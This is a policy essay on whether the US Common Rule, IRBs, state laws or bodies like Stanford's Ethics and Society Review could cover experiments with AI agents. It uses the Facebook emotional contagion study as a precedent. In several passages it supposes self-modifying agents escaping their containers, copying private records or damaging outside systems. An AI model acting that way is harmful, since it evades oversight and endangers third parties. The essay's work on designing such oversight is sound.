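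An agency can adopt the Common Rule through its own rulemaking. In the Federal Register's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2022), AmeriCorps, the national service agency, proposed doing so. When an agency joins, more research comes under the rule, but the agency also adopts the shared definition of a human subject.

The rule therefore does not cover a company that pays for its own test of which messages best persuade strangers, even though the strangers would meet the rule's definition of human subjects.

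### Facebook's experiment on its users

The best-known private experiment with human subjects tested whether emotions spread through social networks. Adam Kramer of Facebook published it in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on it at Cornell University, as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*.

For one week in January 2012, Facebook's software withheld some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. For comparison groups, the software withheld posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse, though the effects were tiny.

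If the Common Rule had covered the study, these users would have been human subjects, because the researchers manipulated what they saw and analyzed how they behaved. The paper treated users' agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but that agreement did not describe the experiment or offer a way to decline it. The rule would have required both unless a review board waived them.

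Cornell said in a June 2014 statement that its review board had concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in human research, because Facebook had conducted the experiment independently and he had access only to the results, not to individual, identifiable data. The university therefore did not require a review.

An institution has duties under the rule only if it is "engaged" in the research. Under OHRP's 2008 guidance, that depends mainly on whether the institution's staff obtain data by dealing with subjects, obtain identifiable private information, or obtain consent. Helping to write a paper about the results doesn't count. Cornell's reading fits this guidance. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, so two academics helped plan an experiment on nearly 700,000 people without any university board having to consider it beforehand.

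The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, later published an editorial expression of concern. It accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. In October 2014 Facebook announced a stricter internal process for reviewing its research, and it was free to design that process as it liked.

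A company could use the same arrangement to study agents. Suppose a professor helps design the messages that a company's agent sends to strangers, and the company gives her only the totals. By Cornell's reasoning, her university is not engaged in the research. If the company sends her the strangers' replies with their names attached, the university probably is engaged. If HHS funds the work through a grant to her university, OHRP's guidance generally treats the university as engaged even when the company does everything that involves people.

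### The promise to cover unfunded research

Before an institution engages in nonexempt research with federal support, it must give a written assurance that it will follow the rule. Institutions usually file a Federalwide Assurance with OHRP, and other agencies must accept it if it is appropriate for the research. The form has included a box that a university can check to promise that it will also apply the Common Rule to research without federal funding.

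In its summary of the 2018 revision, the health system Geisinger predicted that this practice would end, with assurances and federal oversight limited to federally conducted or supported research. But the box remained. OHRP announced in June 2025 that it planned to remove the box, but according to Report on Research Compliance, the office had not followed up by January 2026, after losing staff and its director. The office is still working, though. Its HHS news page, last reviewed in August 2026, lists newsletters from that year.

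Universities can already uncheck the box, but some have hesitated because OHRP has issued no guidance on what they may do instead. HHS terminated SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, in March 2025. Most members of its successor, NACHRP, served on SACHRP, and the new committee's first project concerns research that neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules cover. Several hundred people watched its webcast on the subject in December 2025.

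NACHRP wants to let a university's IRB office approve such studies itself if they pose no more than minimal risk. Eric Mah, one of its members, said a reviewer should first ask what the study involves and how risky it is. The reviewer would then apply the Belmont principles without having to find the exact exemption category. Mah would still send every study with more than minimal risk to a full board, whoever funds it.

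Unlike the Common Rule, this proposal would put risk near the beginning of the review. But it would count only risk to participants, so reviewers would still have nothing to assess in a contained agent experiment. The result is the same at a university that keeps the box checked, because it has promised to apply the Common Rule as written, including the definition of a human subject.

The box does matter for agents that deal with people. Suppose a foundation pays for a university study in which an agent tries different tones on open-source maintainers. If the university has checked the box, the study needs the same review as a federally funded one. If it hasn't, review depends on the university's own policy and on state law.

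### State laws

The Common Rule leaves in place state, local and tribal laws that give human subjects additional protection. One of the broadest is a 2002 Maryland statute that requires anyone who conducts research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even where those regulations would not otherwise apply. A private company that experiments on people in Maryland is therefore bound by rules that it could ignore in many other states.

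In 2014, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry asked Maryland's attorney general to act against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, which had both experimented on their users. They argued that the statute covered both companies. Their argument depended on the users being human subjects, which is fairly easy to show when a company changes what people see and studies how they respond.

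The Maryland statute incorporates the federal regulations, including later revisions, so the natural reading is that it keeps the federal definition of a human subject. On that reading, the statute makes more people follow the rule but requires no more review of a contained agent experiment than the federal rule does.

Other states have their own definitions. New York's law on human research defines a human subject partly by exposure to possible injury, but the person must be exposed by participating as a subject, and the research must involve a physical or psychological intervention upon the subject's body. California's law on human experimentation concerns medical experiments. Neither law would cover software running in isolation or, usually, an agent that only sends emails.

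### The revision that HHS is planning

The federal regulatory agenda lists HHS's planned revision of the Common Rule as RIN 0937-AA16. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), by an association of public universities, gives the revision's title as "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight" and places it at the "proposed rule stage", a label agencies use while still preparing a proposal. The government posted the agenda on July 3, 2026. According to LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026), it covers actions that agencies expect to take within 12 months.

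The entry mentions wider exemptions, lighter review of trivial changes, and a clearer account of "undue influence" on subjects. בליזובסקי (2026), an Israeli journalist, reports in *ממשל טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם* that HHS also wants the rule to suit health systems that combine research with routine care. HHS acknowledges that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. It has not published the text of the new exemptions, so nobody outside the government can tell which studies they would cover or who would decide.

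Agencies normally send significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, a government list of 173 rules awaiting that review in late October 2026, does not include this one, so HHS had probably not sent it by then.

HHS has announced nothing that would change the definition of a human subject. Its stated aim of "clarifying terminology" could conceivably affect the definition, but the examples suggest other changes. Wider exemptions cannot bring a contained agent experiment under review, but they might remove the review requirement for some studies in which agents interact with people.

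Gill, whose newsletter opposes the plan, quotes a passage in which HHS promises "a more risk-based application of human subjects protections requirements". HHS is describing how to distribute effort among studies of people, so the promise doesn't extend to projects without human subjects, even a dangerous agent experiment that deserves more attention than a harmless survey.

### Five routes to review

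Agencies, universities and funders could still extend review to contained agent experiments, and the table compares five ways to do so. None of the five would by itself bind a private company that takes no federal money and falls outside the agencies' regulatory authority.

| Route | Who decides | What it needs | Could it cover a contained experiment on a federal grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment under 46.101(c) | Head of the agency | A finding that the rule covers the activity | Probably not |
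| Requirement under 46.101(d) | Head of the agency | A decision to apply some or all of the rule to uncovered research | Yes, on the plain text |
| A new definition | The agencies that share the rule | A proposal, public comments and a final rule | Yes |
| University policy | The university | Its own decision and enough reviewers | Yes |
| A separate review | A funder or institution | A condition on money or facilities | Yes |

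Under 46.101(c), an agency head has the final say over what the rule covers and can use it to settle disputed cases. The head could decide that an AI agent's email counts as communication by its investigator, or that a laboratory "obtains" the private records its agent copies. The judgment must be consistent with the Belmont principles, which favor protecting people where the rule's text is unclear.

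The Common Rule's text leaves little doubt that a contained experiment with an AI agent has no human subjects. Counting the agent as a subject, or counting strangers it might someday harm, would mean writing a new definition.

Section 46.101(d) lets an agency head require that research "not otherwise covered by this policy" comply with some or all of the Common Rule. The requirement can apply to one activity or a whole class, as long as the agency conducts, supports or regulates the research. The National Science Foundation, for example, could require its grantees to have a committee check an AI agent's isolation before they let it rewrite its own code.

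The agency would have to choose its requirements carefully, because many of the rule's provisions make no sense without human subjects. A contained experiment would have no one to give informed consent and no subjects to select fairly. But the agency could borrow the rule's requirements for advance review, record keeping, and prompt reporting of unexpected dangers, along with the power to suspend a study. It would also have to write a new standard for approval, since the existing one weighs risks to subjects.

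The rule makes it easier, at least on paper, to extend these requirements than to waive them. An agency head who waives them must normally publish a notice that justifies the decision and explains how it fits the Belmont principles. The rule sets no such conditions for an extension, although other administrative law might require the agency to seek public comment.

A grantee could object that a policy for protecting human subjects cannot govern research that has none. The statute behind HHS's version also refers to research involving human subjects. On this view, 46.101(d) covers only studies of people that the rule otherwise leaves out, such as exempt surveys. The agency could answer that 46.101(a) refers to "research involving human subjects" while 46.101(d) uses only "research activities", and that this difference should be read as deliberate. If that argument failed, the agency could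 try to impose the same requirements as an ordinary condition of its grants.

There is no well-known case of an agency using 46.101(d) for research without human subjects. The Department of Energy has done something comparable under its own policy, which counts certain studies that deliberately modify people's surroundings as human subjects research, such as releasing a tracer to follow airflow through occupied places. The policy is a useful precedent for an agent that changes a website patients rely on, but a weaker one for a contained agent, since nobody occupies its computing environment.

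Extending the rule by changing its definition of a human subject can be slow. In the last revision, more than seven years passed between the first formal notice, HHS's *ANPRM for Revision to Common Rule*, and general compliance. Merrimack College's *The Common Rule* nevertheless describes the definition as "substantively unchanged". The agencies replaced "data" with "information or biospecimens" and added verbs such as "using" and "analyzing" to clarify what OHRP already understood by "obtaining".

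The number of agencies involved also makes the rule harder to change. According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS and 15 other agencies issued the 2017 revision jointly. HHS could try to change its own version alone, but a university might then have to apply different definitions to grants from different agencies. Aligning rules is slow even within HHS, where the FDA proposed in September 2022 to harmonize its human subjects rules with the Common Rule and had not finished by April 2026.

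Deleting "about whom" or adding another verb would not extend the rule to contained agent experiments, because the definition would still require a living individual. To cover these experiments, the agencies would have to add a second trigger, such as a serious potential for harm, and specify how serious and how likely the harm must be.

The agencies have also been cautious about widening the rule's reach. In 2015 they proposed covering clinical trials without federal funding at institutions that receive federal support for other research, but they dropped this from the final text. *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017) lists "reducing burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators" among the revision's purposes.

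Congress could apply the rule to private companies, much as Maryland did. Senator John Glenn introduced a bill in 1997 to extend federal protections to human subjects regardless of who funded the research, but it did not become law. A similar bill today would cover a company's persuasion experiments, but not contained agents unless Congress also changed the definition of a human subject.

**University policy.** A university can require review of agent experiments without a change in federal rules. It could add a question about self-modifying agents to the form that researchers already complete for a grant, then send risky projects to reviewers who understand that kind of work. Such a policy could take effect within months. However, it would apply only at that university, and faculty members who found it burdensome might do the work with a company instead.

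### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has tried the last route, a separate review. *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues, describes a panel that examines a project's risks to society and to groups within it. Most of these are risks that an IRB may not weigh because they come from applying the results. The panel began with a grant program run by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

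The process has four steps:

1. Researchers attach a statement to their grant proposal that describes the project's risks to society and how they will reduce them.
2. The grant program judges the proposals on their merits and sends the promising ones to the panel.
3. Faculty members from several disciplines read each statement and, where necessary, ask the researchers to improve their plans.
4. The panel reports to the program, which releases no money until the researchers have completed the process.

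Review does not depend on a project having a human subject, so a proposal to build a self-modifying agent would go through the same steps as a proposal to survey patients. The condition on funding gives researchers a reason to cooperate even though no regulation requires them to.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. The issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to include a wider range of people in planning, misuse of the results, and whether datasets represented the right populations. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed and interviewed researchers who had gone through the process. All respondents were willing to submit future projects to the panel, and 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research.

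These results are encouraging but limited. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% ran from 37% to 77%. The researchers were reporting on their own projects, and some may have wanted to please a body connected to their funder. The study also did not measure whether the changes prevented any harm, which would be very hard to do. It does show that a university can review AI projects before they start without first establishing that they involve human subjects, and that researchers will tolerate such review.

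Under Stanford's model, a panel meets before the grant begins and can ask about a contained agent's isolation and potential misuse, but the agent may change a great deal in the following year. The panel would need to specify which changes require another review. A review tied to one grant program also does not cover projects with other funding.

### Should the work go to review boards?

The practical case for using IRBs is that nearly every research university already has one or relies on one. They have staff, records and application forms, and researchers know that they cannot ignore an IRB's decisions. A new committee would have to establish all of this. Critics can reply that an existing office is useful only if it has time for the work. Ben Mooso, an IRB specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, said on NACHRP's webcast that boards face more work with the same resources or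 fewer, and that universities often turn IRB offices into a single stop for all research compliance.

Boards also review a study before it begins. Facebook's critics learned about its experiment more than two years after it took place, too late to stop it. Advance review matters at least as much for an agent that could damage outside systems within minutes. This is a strong argument for early review, but not for choosing an IRB to do it, since Stanford's panel also reviews studies in advance.

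The most obvious objection is expertise, since a board that can judge a consent form may not know whether an agent can escape from its container. Supporters can answer that boards already invite outside specialists and could add computer security experts as members. That would work for an occasional study, but if a university ran hundreds of agent experiments, the specialists would do nearly all the reviewing, and the rest of the board would add little to a project with no human participants.

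A better answer to the workload objection is that universities will free some of reviewers' time if they adopt the lighter process that NACHRP favors. Molly Klote, a former director of OHRP, complains that reviewers waste effort on "formatting errors in no-risk consent forms" and endless debates over exemption categories. Most contained experiments would need only a short check of what the agent can reach. But Klote wants the time saved to go to participants in high-risk research, and they have a strong claim to it.

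One objection is that IRBs exist to protect the people in a study, and a board that also reviews software experiments may do that job less well. The reply is that boards' duties already extend beyond subjects, since they must have procedures for reporting unexpected risks to "others". This is persuasive when an agent study has human subjects and also endangers strangers, but much less so when the study has no subjects, because protecting subjects is a board's main function.

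Universities already have a model for dividing review among committees. Institutional biosafety committees review research that uses recombinant DNA, whether or not it has a human subject. Under NIH's guidelines, an institution that receives any NIH support for such research must apply them to all of its recombinant DNA work, including work funded by others. An agent-safety committee could work the same way. It would review projects in which an agent can change itself or reach outside systems, and it would send a project to the IRB whenever the agent was going to deal with people.
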